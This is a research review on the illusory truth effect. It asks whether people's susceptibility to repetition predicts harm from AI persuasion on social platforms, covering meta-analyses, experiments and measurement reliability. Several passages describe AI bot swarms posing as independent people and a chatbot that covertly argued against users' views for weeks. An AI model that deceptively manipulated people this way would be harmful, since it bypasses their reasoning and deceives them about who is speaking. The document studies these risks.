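# Does susceptibility to the illusory truth effect predict who is harmed by AI persuasion on social platforms?

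## What would it take to predict who is harmed?

The illusory truth effect is people's tendency to find a claim more believable if they have seen it before, whether or not it is true. Psychologists have studied it since 1977, mostly with trivia. It now also comes up in arguments about social media, because software can post the same false claim repeatedly, under different names and in different words, at very little cost. There are several steps in the natural inference that the people most swayed by repetition are also the most at risk, and each step could fail.

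### The standard experiment

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino first reported the effect in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity* (1977). They asked people to rate how certain they were that each of 60 statements was true or false, in three sessions two weeks apart. The statements were plausible but obscure, and covered fields such as politics, sports and the arts. *That's just like, your opinion, man*, a 2023 paper on repeated opinions, includes two of them, the true claim that in Malaysia a man jailed for drunkenness takes his wife to jail with him, and the false claim that divorce exists only in technically advanced societies. Ratings rose for statements repeated at every session, whether true or false, and did not change for the rest.

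Later researchers settled on a design with three phases. In the exposure phase, people read a list of statements. The second phase is a delay of anywhere from zero to several weeks. In the test phase, people rate the truth of a mix of old and new statements, and the researchers compare the ratings for the two kinds of statement.

Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, tested the illusory truth effect with 567 British participants. During exposure, participants sorted statements by topic without judging whether they were true. At test, they rated repeated and new statements from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true). The researchers had chosen the statements that left people most uncertain in a pretest. These included a true statement that the area between the eyebrows is called the glabella and a false one that a galactic year lasts 2,500 Earth years. Which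 statements were repeated varied between participants, so differences between the statements themselves could not explain the gap in ratings. Repeated statements averaged 4.52 and new ones 4.14.

Most experiments of this kind are short. *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)* (Lesche and Stump, 2026) compiles raw data from 59 studies with more than 12,000 participants. People rated about 63 statements on average, and in nearly nine out of ten set-ups exactly half were repeats. Almost three quarters of the test phases took place on the same day as the exposure, after an average gap of about four minutes.

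Suppose a study asks Rosa and Tom to rate eight false claims from 1 to 7, and each has seen four of the claims before.

| | Repeated claims | Average | New claims | Average | Individual truth effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 5, 4, 6, 5 | 5.0 | 4, 4, 5, 3 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Tom | 6, 6, 5, 7 | 6.0 | 6, 5, 6, 7 | 6.0 | 0 |

The last column shows the individual truth effect, which is a person's average rating of repeated claims minus their average rating of new ones. Rosa is unsure about claims she has never seen, and repetition makes her more inclined to believe them. Tom believes almost everything from the start, and repetition doesn't raise his ratings.

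To compare studies that use different scales, researchers calculate an effect size by dividing the difference between two conditions by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores scatter around their average. In the experiment by Henderson and colleagues, the difference was 0.38 points and the standard deviation was about 1.4 points, so the effect size was roughly 0.27. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. At 0.27, a randomly chosen rating of a repeated claim would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a new claim about 58 times in 100, ignoring ties. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) reports an effect size of 0.37 across the literature.

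These are averages, so they don't show which people are most affected. If repetition added exactly 0.38 points to everyone's ratings, the effect would be very reliable, but knowing about it wouldn't help a researcher predict who is more at risk than others. Prediction requires differences between people, so it matters whether a moderator, which is anything that makes an effect larger or smaller, is a feature of the person, the message or the setting. A warning that some statements may be false is a feature of the setting. It may help a platform decide what to put on the screen, but it doesn't help tell Rosa and Tom apart.

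### What "susceptible" can mean

In everyday speech, we would probably call Tom, not Rosa, susceptible, because he believes falsehoods at first sight. Researchers measure this kind of susceptibility by showing people claims or headlines once and asking how accurate they seem. People judge accuracy better than their reputation suggests. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 67 articles covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries and found that people rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, a large gap. They erred more towards doubting true news than believing false news.

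Rosa is susceptible in the sense that matters for the illusory truth effect because repetition increases her belief, whatever her starting point. People who tend to believe false claims at first might also gain more belief from repetition, but there is some reason to think they don't. Ye and colleagues note that motivation, thinking style, cognitive ability and knowledge influence belief in misinformation but appear to have little impact on how much repetition increases it. A questionnaire that identifies people like Tom could therefore miss people like Rosa.

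People may also change their minds on hearing a good argument, which gives them reasons to believe a claim that repetition alone does not. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which offers people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that process by deceiving them. Experimenters usually measure persuasion by comparing the attitudes of people who heard the argument with those of people who did not.

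Most of the striking recent results on AI persuasion come from conversations in which the model presents arguments rather than repeating a claim. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers, world championship debaters and others over 18,978 conversations, and found that the AI systems were reliably more persuasive. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations with a model could raise belief in a conspiracy theory as well as lower it. Because these models persuade by argument, a person's score on a repetition test need not predict how that person would respond to such a conversation.

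"AI persuasion" means any change in belief, attitude or action that an AI system's messages or conversation bring about, so it covers both debating chatbots and repeated posts. This makes it easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other.

### Why the question has become pressing

A social bot is a social media account run by software. *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, by Marcus, cites a July 2024 case in which the US Department of Justice said it had disrupted a Russia-linked operation whose 968 accounts on X posed as Americans. Model-generated content, meaning text, images, audio or video that a generative AI model produces, may also come from an ordinary person who pasted it in. Readers often can't tell whether a post comes from a bot or a person. This matters for source credibility, which is how expert and trustworthy the audience takes the speaker to be,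 because readers treat an account that passes for a neighbour as they would a neighbour.

Researchers who study repeated climate falsehoods warned in an article for USC Dornsife, a college of the University of Southern California, that as AI-driven bots fill people's feeds, repetition alone may erode public support for climate action.

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) gives the fullest statement of the worry. It describes groups of AI-controlled accounts that keep stable identities, remember past exchanges, coordinate towards a goal and adjust to how people respond, all with little human oversight. Older bots were easy to spot because they pasted identical text. The new ones can vary tone and wording while pushing one message, so readers seem to see many independent people who agree. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues say only that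 harms could follow, and they concede that the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter operation had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They reply that human labour limited what that campaign could do, and that AI removes much of the limit.

A result from ten months later points the other way. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a working chatbot and got 3,160 people to use it. For some users, the chatbot quietly argued against their view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for another group after a single openly persuasive conversation. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments, which pay people to sit through the argument, probably overstate the danger.

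It is less clear how much this should reassure anyone about social platforms. A chatbot depends on its user bringing up something close to the topic, whereas a bot account can post unprompted. The platform's ranking system and users' habits then determine who sees the post.

### Four conditions

A laboratory measure of the illusory truth effect could predict who is harmed only if it (1) ranks people consistently, (2) ranks them the same way when the content comes from bots or AI models on a platform, (3) still matters after accounting for differences in exposure, and (4) concerns beliefs that lead to harm. If any of these conditions fails, the effect could still be real and important for a population as a whole, but a person's score would be a poor guide to whether that person is harmed.

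The measure must first be stable, because the other requirements depend on it. If Rosa gained more than Tom on this test, she should tend to gain more again next month with new claims. Reliability is the correlation one would expect between two such runs on the same people, and when it is near 0 the measure cannot rank them. An individual's truth effect is easily distorted because it is one average minus another and contains the noise of both. If Rosa had answered 3 instead of 5 to a single repeated claim, her effect would have dropped from 1.0 to 0.5, a drop larger than the average effect in the experiment by Henderson and colleagues. Real studies use many more claims per person, which helps, but how much is unclear. People do seem to differ in how much they gain from repetition, as Lesche and Stump report, but attempts to find which traits go with a large gain have had mixed results.

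Even if the ranking of people by susceptibility is stable, it comes from a quiet task with obscure facts and usually no speaker. On a platform, the same person scrolls past posts from named accounts with profile pictures and follower counts, on subjects where they may already have a side. The wording also varies between posts. *AI-Paraphrasing Increases Perceptions of Social Consensus & Belief in False Information* describes an experiment in which a language model reworded copy-and-paste messages from real US disinformation campaigns while keeping their meaning. Repetition might raise belief just as much on a platform, on average, but affect different people most. Or the average effect might shrink while the ranking stays the same. Only the ranking matters for predicting individuals, and an experiment that reports only the average doesn't test whether it holds.

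Exposure, meaning whether and how often a person sees a message, can outweigh every other factor. In the 2016 Russian operation, Schroeder and colleagues note, 1% of users saw 70% of the content. By those figures, the average person in that 1% saw about 230 times as much as the average person outside it. The effect was presumably less than 230 times as large, because each repetition adds less than the one before. Even so, a highly susceptible user who never sees the material is safe from it, and differences in susceptibility would have to be very large to be noticeable when exposure varies this much. They could also matter if the people most swayed by repetition also sought out the accounts that repeat messages. A laboratory test cannot show whether they do, because the experimenter gives everyone the same exposure. Even Velez and colleagues, who controlled the chatbot and took steps to bring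 the subject up more often, found that 40% of the users they were trying to persuade never had a conversation that mentioned it.

Predicting harm also requires knowing whether changes in belief ratings lead to harm. Wrongly thinking that a galactic year lasts 2,500 years harms nobody. Harm requires a belief that someone acts on or that someone else exploits, as when a patient drops a treatment or a saver sends money to a fraudster. A trivia test doesn't measure whether a shift of a third of a point on a seven-point scale makes a person more likely to do such things. Repetition can also protect people. Hasher and colleagues found that it raised belief in true statements as well as false ones, so somebody with Rosa's disposition who mostly hears accurate health advice repeatedly may end up better protected than someone unaffected by repetition.

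## How strong is the effect of repetition, and why does it happen?

Ye and colleagues report an average effect of 0.37, based on 182 studies published between 1977 and 2025, with 31,184 participants. Many studies tested several conditions, so there are 366 effect sizes in total. At 0.37, a repeated claim would get a higher rating than a new one about 60 times in 100.

Before correction, the average effect was 0.57, according to *Supplementary Information to Systematic review and meta-Analysis* by Ye, Attali and colleagues. Small studies tended to report larger effects than big ones, as one would expect if researchers with small samples and disappointing results often didn't publish. So Ye and colleagues modelled how the effect changes with a study's precision and estimated it for a perfectly precise study. This lowered the estimate by about a third, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.30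 to 0.44.

They warn that this kind of correction becomes less accurate when studies differ a lot from one another, as these do. They also had to fill in missing statistics for many results, though using other plausible values kept the average between 0.35 and 0.44. It would be surprising if the true average were zero, but 0.37 is only approximate.

The effect also varies widely between experiments. Based on the variance estimates in the meta-analysis, the true effect has a standard deviation of about 0.45 across set-ups, which is larger than the average effect. One design might produce an effect of 0.8 and another none at all. These estimates don't measure how much people differ within an experiment.

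### What makes the effect larger or smaller

Differences in design explain about 37% of the variation between studies. The table gives average effects for some of the conditions Ye and colleagues compared.

| Condition | Effect size (g) | 95% interval | Number of effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statements | 0.41 | 0.33 to 0.48 | 309 |
| News headlines | 0.17 | 0.01 to 0.34 | 43 |
| Opinions and marketing claims | 0.47 | 0.20 to 0.73 | 12 |
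| Just reading or listening at first exposure | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 | 73 |
| Unrelated task at first exposure | 0.42 | 0.34 to 0.50 | 213 |
| Judging truth at first exposure | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 | 78 |
| Test straight after exposure | 0.46 | 0.35 to 0.56 | 135 |
| Test later the same day | 0.33 | 0.23 to 0.43 | 138 |
| Test within a week | 0.36 | 0.21 to 0.50 | 47 |
| Test after more than a week | 0.25 | 0.06 to 0.44 | 41 |
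| Warning before exposure | 0.34 | 0.25 to 0.43 | 163 |
| No warning before exposure | 0.44 | 0.32 to 0.57 | 41 |
| Warning before test | 0.38 | 0.27 to 0.48 | 66 |
| No warning before test | 0.37 | 0.26 to 0.49 | 41 |

These rows mostly compare different studies, so a gap between two of them could come from other differences between the studies. Ye and colleagues therefore also ran a regression that held the other features constant.

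Of the materials in the table, headlines are closest to what people see on a platform, and their effect is less than half that of ordinary statements. With an effect size of 0.17, a repeated headline would be rated truer than a new one about 55 times in 100. Ye and colleagues suggest that researchers chose many of the headlines as examples of misinformation, without checking that readers would be unsure about them. They also suggest that the look of a social media post might make readers more wary.

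People who had to judge whether a statement was true when they first saw it later showed almost no illusory truth effect. Ye and colleagues think being asked to judge prompts people to recall what they know, so they rely less on how familiar the statement feels. But the protection seems to last only about two days, and most people scrolling through a feed don't rate each post for accuracy.

The discouraging result for warnings is weak evidence, partly because many papers didn't make clear whether participants had received a warning. Ye and colleagues couldn't classify 162 of the 366 effect sizes for warnings before exposure, or 259 for warnings before the test. A general warning also leaves readers to work out which statements are false. When experimenters marked particular statements as false at first exposure, the average effect across methods was −0.18, meaning that people believed those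 statements less than new ones. Telling people after the exposure phase which statements were false produced an effect of −0.90, while simple "false" labels produced 0.27, which was not reliably better than no label. Those two figures come from only seven and five effect sizes, respectively.

The effect falls unevenly as the delay grows, and the regression showed no steady decline. An experiment that varies the delay is better evidence than a comparison between studies. Henderson and colleagues ran one and found that the effect was largest when the two encounters were minutes apart and smaller after days or weeks.

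### What happens after the second time

Ye and colleagues left out studies in which people saw a statement several times before the test, so their average is a poor guide to the effect of a bot that posts the same claim every day.

Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements, such as one about the length of a giraffe's pregnancy, and asked how interesting each was. Some statements appeared once and others as many as 27 times in one session of about an hour. A week later, participants rated the truth of those statements and some new ones from 1 (not truthful) to 6 (very truthful).

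| Earlier exposures | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 18 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (51 people) | 3.76 | 4.27 | 4.51 | 4.49 | 4.49 | 4.69 | – | – |
| Experiment 2 (57 people) | 3.64 | 4.26 | – | – | – | 4.78 | 4.72 | 4.87 |

Belief rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so each exposure added less than the one before. In the second experiment, the first exposure added 0.62 points and the next 26 together added 0.61. If that held on a platform, an operator would gain about as much belief by reaching a new person once as by showing the same claim 26 more times to someone who had already seen it once.

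The samples were small, and Hassan and Barber used only true statements to avoid leaving participants with false beliefs. Nobody in the experiment was trying to persuade anyone, either. Hassan and Barber describe an earlier study by Koch and Zerback, who put one sentence about microcredit into a newspaper interview up to seven times. Repetition made the sentence more believable, but it also made readers suspect that someone was trying to persuade them, which lowered their belief. Crude repetition from a single account might therefore undo some of its own effect.

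### Outside the laboratory

In *The effects of repetition on belief in naturalistic settings*, Fazio, Pillai and Patel texted American participants five trivia statements a day for 15 days and asked them to reply with a rating of how interesting each one was. On day 16, 435 people rated the accuracy of ten key statements, half of them true, on a six-point scale. Counting this final survey, they had seen each statement 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 times.

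Belief again rose with the logarithm of the number of views, by 0.25 points per unit, so going from one view to 16 added at least 0.7 points. True statements scored 0.93 points higher than false ones on average, so enough repetition can raise belief by an amount comparable to the gap between true and false statements. Repetition raised belief in true and false statements equally. Whether the messages came on consecutive days or several days apart made no detectable difference.

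This is good evidence that the effect persists in everyday life over two weeks. However, Fazio and colleagues paid people for each reply, which gave them a reason to read every message. They mention only one similar earlier study, in which Boehm hung posters with trivia statements around a university campus in 1994. Belief in the statements rose, but there were only two, and nobody knew how often each student had looked at a poster.

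In *The robustness of repetition-based illusory truth and certainty effects in social media*, Stump, Hartmann and Klauer (2026) tested whether the look of a platform weakens the effect. Their 165 participants read a set of statements, did an unrelated task for five minutes, and then judged old and new statements laid out as Instagram posts. By their fitted model, a typical participant called about 54% of the new statements true and about 89% of the repeated ones. Some participants also saw like counts. A low count made posts somewhat less believable, mainly new ones, but seeing likes didn't reduce the effect of repetition.

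This effect is far larger than the average for headlines. Stump and colleagues chose statements so obscure that participants could not tell the true ones from the false, which left them little besides familiarity to judge by. Their result suggests that the small effect for headlines is due more to what headlines are about than to how a post looks.

### Why repetition makes a claim seem truer

Most psychologists explain the effect by processing fluency, which is how easy a statement feels to take in. Reading a claim once makes it easier to read the next time. People have learned that statements that are easy to process are often true, so they take the ease as a sign of truth without noticing that it came from having read the claim before. Hassan and Barber cite supporting experiments in which people rated unrepeated statements as truer when they were presented in a legible font or a clear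 accent. Ye and colleagues cite work in which people who learned to connect ease with falsehood then believed repeated statements less.

Across three experiments in *Judging fast and slow*, Nadarevic, Schnuerch and Stegemann (2021) found that the effect did not grow under time pressure, though they had expected people in a hurry to rely more on the feeling of fluency. Fluency may still be the cause, but people don't seem to rely on it only when they have no time to think.

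On this account, a feed full of falsehoods is dangerous because ease of processing increases belief in false claims as much as in true ones, unless users come to associate familiar claims with lies. The effect of ease also seems to depend on contrast. According to Lesche and Stump, earlier research found it reliably only when people judged easy and harder statements together. If so, repeating a claim should increase belief in it more when the surrounding posts are new than when everything in the feed is familiar.

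Unkelbach and Rom's referential theory explains the effect through links in memory. For example, a reader who sees the statement that the area between the eyebrows is called the glabella knows about eyebrows but probably has no link between them and the word "glabella". Reading the statement creates a link, and repetition strengthens it. When the reader later judges the statement, it seems true because its parts fit together in memory. The two theories overlap because well-connected ideas are also easier to process, and Ye and colleagues say their data cannot distinguish between them.

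In the referential theory, however, the meaning of the claims matters more. Repetition should most increase belief in false claims that support each other and fit what a user already believes. It should have little effect on a claim that clashes with the user's other beliefs, since repeating the claim activates links that contradict it as well as links that support it. Changing the wording shouldn't matter much if the meaning stays the same.

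### Is it reasonable to trust repetition?

Orchinik, Rand and Bhui (2024), in *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect*, argue that believing repeated claims is a sensible habit in a world where most information is true. As a simplified example with made-up numbers, suppose a source could make ten true and ten false claims, and four out of five claims it does make are true. Each true claim then comes up 8% of the time and each false one 2%. A reader who starts out undecided about a claim should put the odds at four to one in its favour after hearing it once, and sixteen to one after hearing it twice.

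If the source never made mistakes, a reader could be certain of the claim after hearing it once, and repetition would add nothing. So the argument applies to sources that are mostly right but sometimes wrong. If four out of five of the source's claims were false, each repetition should make the reader more doubtful.

Orchinik and colleagues showed nearly 5,000 people one of two feeds of 16 headlines. Twelve of the headlines were true in one feed, and only four in the other. Both feeds repeated the same number of true and false headlines. Participants said whether they would like, comment on or share the headlines, and later rated how much they believed a mix of old and new ones on a 100-point scale. Repetition increased belief much less in the mostly false feed. According to the abstract of the preprint *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect*, most people who saw that feed showed no effect, and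 some used repetition as a reason to believe a headline less. The average effects were all modest, between 0.8 and 3.8 points depending on which headlines the researchers compared.

Ye and colleagues' meta-analysis found that the share of true statements in a study made no difference to the effect of repetition. But their estimate of the difference between an all-false and an all-true study ran from −0.39 to 0.35, so the difference could be as large as the average effect. Most people also can't tell that a list of obscure trivia is mostly false, but they may notice it with news.

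Readers have reason to be wary of advertising, yet *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* reports the effect in contexts of both low and high advertising exposure. This casts some doubt on the idea that people readily adjust to untrustworthy surroundings.

If Orchinik and colleagues are right, users who realise that their feed is full of falsehoods should largely stop trusting repetition there. Those who don't realise it are vulnerable because they apply a habit that serves them well elsewhere. Trusting repetition also makes sense only if each repetition is an independent report. If one operator posts a claim from fifty accounts, the fifty posts carry no more evidence than one, but a reader who takes them for fifty people will count each as separate evidence.

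### Does knowing better help?

Fazio, Brashier, Payne and Marsh (2015) found in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* that repetition raised belief even in statements that contradicted participants' own knowledge, such as the claim that the leopard is the fastest land animal. They called this "knowledge neglect". They used questions that most people can answer and checked afterwards what each participant knew. Psychologists had long assumed that repetition works only when people have no idea whether a claim is true.

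They also compared two models of how people judge whether a statement is true. In the knowledge-first model, people search their memory and, if they find the answer, use it, however familiar the statement feels. If the search fails, they answer "true" if the statement feels easy and guess if it doesn't. In the fluency-first model, people answer "true" straight away if the statement feels easy, and search their memory only if it doesn't.

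A hypothetical example shows where the models differ. Suppose people judge a false statement, and ease of processing leads them to answer "true" 20% of the time if the statement is new and 40% of the time if they have seen it before. People who guess answer "true" half the time.

| | Say "true" when new | Say "true" when repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can recall the answer, either model | 60% | 70% |
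| 95% can recall it, knowledge-first | 3% | 3.5% |
| 95% can recall it, fluency-first | 22% | 41.5% |

The models make identical predictions when nobody knows the answer, and differ most for falsehoods that almost everyone can recognise. The 2015 data fitted the fluency-first model better, which suggested that even well-informed people are susceptible to the effect.

Shechter and Klauer challenged this conclusion in *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025). They pointed out that the 2015 study counted a falsehood as "known" if as few as 60% of a separate group got it right, so many participants may not have known it was false. They also argued that it is easier to confirm a true statement from memory than to refute a false one, and changed the knowledge-first model to allow for this. When they refitted both models to seven existing data sets, neither fit clearly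 better.

A later experiment with 198 people included absurd falsehoods as well as plausible ones. Repetition had an effect of 0.37 on true statements, 0.25 on plausible falsehoods and 0.17 on absurd ones. The knowledge-first model fitted these results well, and the fluency-first model fitted them badly.

A second experiment, with 126 students in Germany, gave less clear results. Participants read a hint before judging some statements. For instance, they read that helicopters need fuel while gliders do not before judging whether a helicopter is an aeroplane without an engine. The hints made people much more accurate but didn't shrink the effect of repetition, although the knowledge-first model suggests they should have. That model still fitted better than its rival, mainly because repetition increased belief in true statements more than in false ones, a pattern that neither model predicts.

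Later work hasn't settled the matter. Stump and colleagues also found that a knowledge-first model fitted best, but their participants knew almost none of the answers, so the data could show little about the effect of having knowledge. Their fluency-first model fitted only slightly worse. Schmidt and Heck, whose work appears in the University of Marburg's *New Preprint on Repetition-Based Truth Effect* (2024), stress that the comparison depends on the models' auxiliary assumptions.

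The small effect for absurd claims is also hard to interpret. If repetition makes every claim seem slightly more plausible, by the same amount, someone who was undecided may now answer "true", while someone who is certain that the Earth isn't square will still answer "false", and the experiment will record no change. Repetition may therefore have some influence on absurd claims that the usual questions are not sensitive enough to detect. But a falsehood that nearly everyone recognises would still make poor propaganda.

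Political and scientific disputes fall somewhere in between, since people may hold a firm view without knowing the facts behind each claim. In *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments with 47 and 110 people who accepted climate science. Participants read claims that fitted the views of either climate scientists or sceptics, then rated them 15 minutes later alongside new ones. They believed the scientists' claims more, but a single earlier reading raised belief in the sceptics' claims too, by 0.48 points on a six-point scale in the first experiment and 0.63 in the second. The gain was not significantly smaller than for claims they agreed with, and it appeared even among the people most alarmed about climate change. In the second experiment, the average rating of a sceptical claim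 rose from 3.02 to 3.65, crossing the middle of the scale.

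## Does the effect sort people into more and less susceptible?

In the climate experiments by Jiang and colleagues, having read a sceptic's claim once before raised belief in it by about half a point on average. Everyone may have gained half a point, or a quarter of the readers may have gained two points and the rest nothing. If people differ like that, large gains should be associated with some trait, such as intelligence, age or a habit of trusting first impressions. Psychologists have looked for such traits since the early 1990s, and their results conflict.

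### Traits that matter in one study and not in the next

In *Investigating the robustness of the illusory truth effect across individual differences* (2020), De keersmaecker, Dunning and colleagues ran seven studies with 2,196 people in all. They had reasons to expect that some people would be more susceptible than others. People with high cognitive ability should process a statement more thoroughly and remember it better, which should make repetition more effective. People with a strong need for cognitive closure, who want a firm answer and dislike ambiguity, might rely on familiarity to settle a question. Analytic thinkers might instead question the feeling that a statement is true.

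The researchers measured ability by giving some participants 12 minutes to work through 45 reasoning problems and asking others to match 50 words to four pictures. Some participants took the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose puzzles have an obvious answer that is wrong. Others filled in questionnaires about how they make decisions. Everyone also judged a mix of repeated and new statements. These were trivia in six studies and political headlines in the seventh.

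De keersmaecker and colleagues found that repetition raised belief in all seven of their studies, but no trait consistently predicted by how much. A preference for rational thinking was associated with a larger gain in one study and a smaller gain in the next. The researchers then pooled the results for each trait and calculated Bayes factors. Depending on the trait, the data were 6.5 to 21 times as likely if the trait was unrelated to the size of the effect as if it was related.

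Stump, Rummel and Voss (2021), in *Is it all about the feeling?*, found links between two traits and the size of the effect. Their 97 students sorted 60 statements by topic, then judged whether half of them were true ten minutes later and the other half after a week, each time mixed with 30 new ones. After ten minutes, repetition had a larger effect on students with a high need for closure and a smaller one on students who prefer to deliberate before deciding. The fitted model predicts that a student one standard deviation above the average need for closure would call about 78% of repeated statements true, compared with about 69% for a student one standard deviation below it. Both would call about half of the new statements true. After a week, neither trait made a significant difference.

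In a second experiment, with 69 students, a high need for closure was again linked to a larger effect, but the result for deliberation did not replicate. The link with closure looked weaker after a week than after ten minutes, but the drop was not statistically significant, so the evidence that the link fades comes mostly from the first experiment.

The evidence for the links is also weaker than the significance tests suggest. The statistical model in both experiments let students differ in how often they answered "true", but it assumed that repetition had the same effect on students with the same questionnaire scores. Stump and colleagues tried a more flexible model on the first experiment but could not get a stable answer from it. If the effect of repetition also varied between students for reasons the questionnaires did not cover, the simpler model would treat each student's 60 answers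 as separate evidence about the trait and overstate how certain the link is.

Need for cognition, or the enjoyment of effortful thinking, is another trait that might predict susceptibility. Two early studies, by Arkes and colleagues and by Boehm, found that it made no difference. According to *Assessing the truth effect's reliability and test–retest stability* (Calio, Nadarevic and Musch, 2025), Newman and colleagues later found that repetition increased belief more in people with a high need for cognition, but only when nobody had warned them that some of the statements were false. A second experiment found a difference in the same direction, but it was not significant.

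People who think harder about a statement the first time process it more deeply, which may make it feel easier the next time, so careful thinkers could be more susceptible to repetition. Zajdler, Rouder and Schnuerch report some support for this idea in *The Truth Effect Depends on Need for Cognition*, a 2026 conference abstract. They used a model that divides people into those who show the effect and those who don't. In two datasets, people who enjoy effortful thinking were more likely to be classified as showing it, although the usual analysis of one of those datasets had found no link.

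*The Psychology of Misinformation Across the Lifespan* (Edelson, Reyna and colleagues, 2024) describes work by Brashier and colleagues in which repetition made younger adults, but not adults over 65, more likely to believe statements that contradicted what they knew. When neither group knew the answer, repetition affected both about equally. Parks and Toth found no link with age for advertising claims. These results are consistent if only knowledge protects older people, because few people know anything that would settle an advertising claim.

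Henderson and colleagues found that older participants showed a larger effect than younger ones when tested immediately, but a slightly smaller one after a month. A laboratory test could therefore rank older people as more or less susceptible than younger people depending on the delay before testing, and it would still not measure how much false content each age group sees.

### How much of a person's score is noise?

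The simplest explanation for the mixed results is that these traits don't matter and a few studies found links by luck. Zajdler and Schnuerch (2026), in *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect*, argue instead that many studies measured each person's truth effect too crudely to detect a link. They reanalysed raw data from 32 studies in which people had rated statements on a scale.

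In their model, each person has an average rating and a true gain from repetition. Single ratings scatter around the value that these two numbers imply, because attention wanders and some claims happen to sound more plausible than others. The standard deviation of this scatter is the trial noise, σ_W. The true gains also vary from person to person, with a standard deviation of σ_B. The signal-to-noise ratio, γ, compares the two:

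γ = σ_B / σ_W

Suppose each person rates L repeated claims and L new ones. An average of L ratings has a noise variance of σ_W²/L. The individual truth effect is one such average minus another, so its noise variance is 2σ_W²/L. Reliability is the share of the variance in people's scores that comes from true differences:

reliability = σ_B² / (σ_B² + 2σ_W²/L) = γ² / (γ² + 2/L)

Adding trials always improves reliability, but slowly if γ is small. Across the 32 studies, γ ranged from 0.03 to 0.81, with a median of 0.41. That median is high for experimental psychology. In the Stroop task, where people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, and in similar tests of attention, γ is about 0.10.

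On a seven-point scale, trial noise is typically about 1.5 points. Rosa and Tom each rated four repeated claims and four new ones, so noise alone would give each of their truth effects a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. Rosa scored only one point higher than Tom, so she may not be more susceptible. With γ at the median, a test this short has a reliability of 0.25.

The median reliability in the 32 studies was 0.62. Such a test can still detect a link with a trait, but the link will look weaker than it is, because the correlation that researchers should expect to see is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the reliability. If the true correlation between need for closure and the truth effect were 0.30, and the closure questionnaire were perfect, they should expect to see:

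0.30 × √0.62 ≈ 0.24

Questionnaires also have measurement error. If this one had a reliability of 0.80, the expected correlation would fall to 0.21. A study needs about 85 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30, but about 175 for one of 0.21. Recruiting more people makes a link easier to detect, but the estimate will still be too low. As Zajdler and Schnuerch point out, the narrower margin of error can then make researchers more confident in a wrong answer.

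This affects how much weight to give the seven studies by De keersmaecker and colleagues, because the three that measured cognitive ability used only ten repeated and ten new statements each. Participants answered "true" or "false", which Zajdler and Schnuerch's model doesn't cover, but the published figures allow a rough check. In the first study, people called 64% of repeated statements true and 42% of new ones. If everyone had answered with exactly those probabilities, chance alone would have given the individual truth effects a standard deviation of about 0.22. The actual standard deviation was 0.29, so real differences between people made up a little under half of the variance. The other two studies give similar results.

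At that reliability, a true correlation of 0.30 with cognitive ability would have shown up as about 0.20, which the 606 people in those three studies should have been enough to detect. A true correlation of 0.10 would have shown up as 0.07 and could easily have been missed. So intelligence probably doesn't make a large difference to the effect, but it may make a small one.

The evidence against a role for need for closure is weaker. De keersmaecker and colleagues measured it in only one study, with 207 students who judged the statements five to seven days after reading them. Stump and colleagues found their clearest link after ten minutes, so the two results may not conflict.

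### What a delay does to the differences

Zajdler and Schnuerch also looked at two studies that tested the same people after different delays, including the experiment by Henderson and colleagues. The table shows their estimates of γ for the Henderson experiment and what the formula implies.

| Time between reading and judging | γ | Standard deviation of true gains, on a 7-point scale | Reliability with 20 claims per condition | Claims per condition for a reliability of 0.75 |
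|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 21 |
| 1 day | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 67 |
| 1 week | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 938 |
| 1 month | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 3,750 |

Trial noise stayed the same throughout, but the true differences between people shrank and had almost disappeared after a month. To rank people reliably at that point, each person would have to judge 7,500 claims, half of them repeated, which would take more than ten hours at five seconds per claim. In the other study, γ fell from 0.15 after ten minutes to 0.05 after a week.

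This is probably because the average effect shrinks too. Across all the datasets, γ was higher where the average effect was larger, with a correlation of 0.76. If repetition never makes anyone believe a claim less, a small average effect leaves little room for people to differ.

Schnuerch, Nadarevic and Rouder (2020), in *The truth revisited*, examined eight datasets and concluded that a minority of people reliably discount repeated statements. Schnuerch's more recent work instead divides people into those who show the effect and those who do not, with no third group who believe statements less after repetition.

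Negative scores are common in raw data, but noise can produce them. In an experiment by Calio and colleagues, repetition raised ratings by an average of 0.19 points on a six-point scale, and 36% of participants scored zero or below. Even if every participant's true gain had been exactly 0.19 points, about a third would still have scored zero or below, given typical trial noise and 20 claims per condition.

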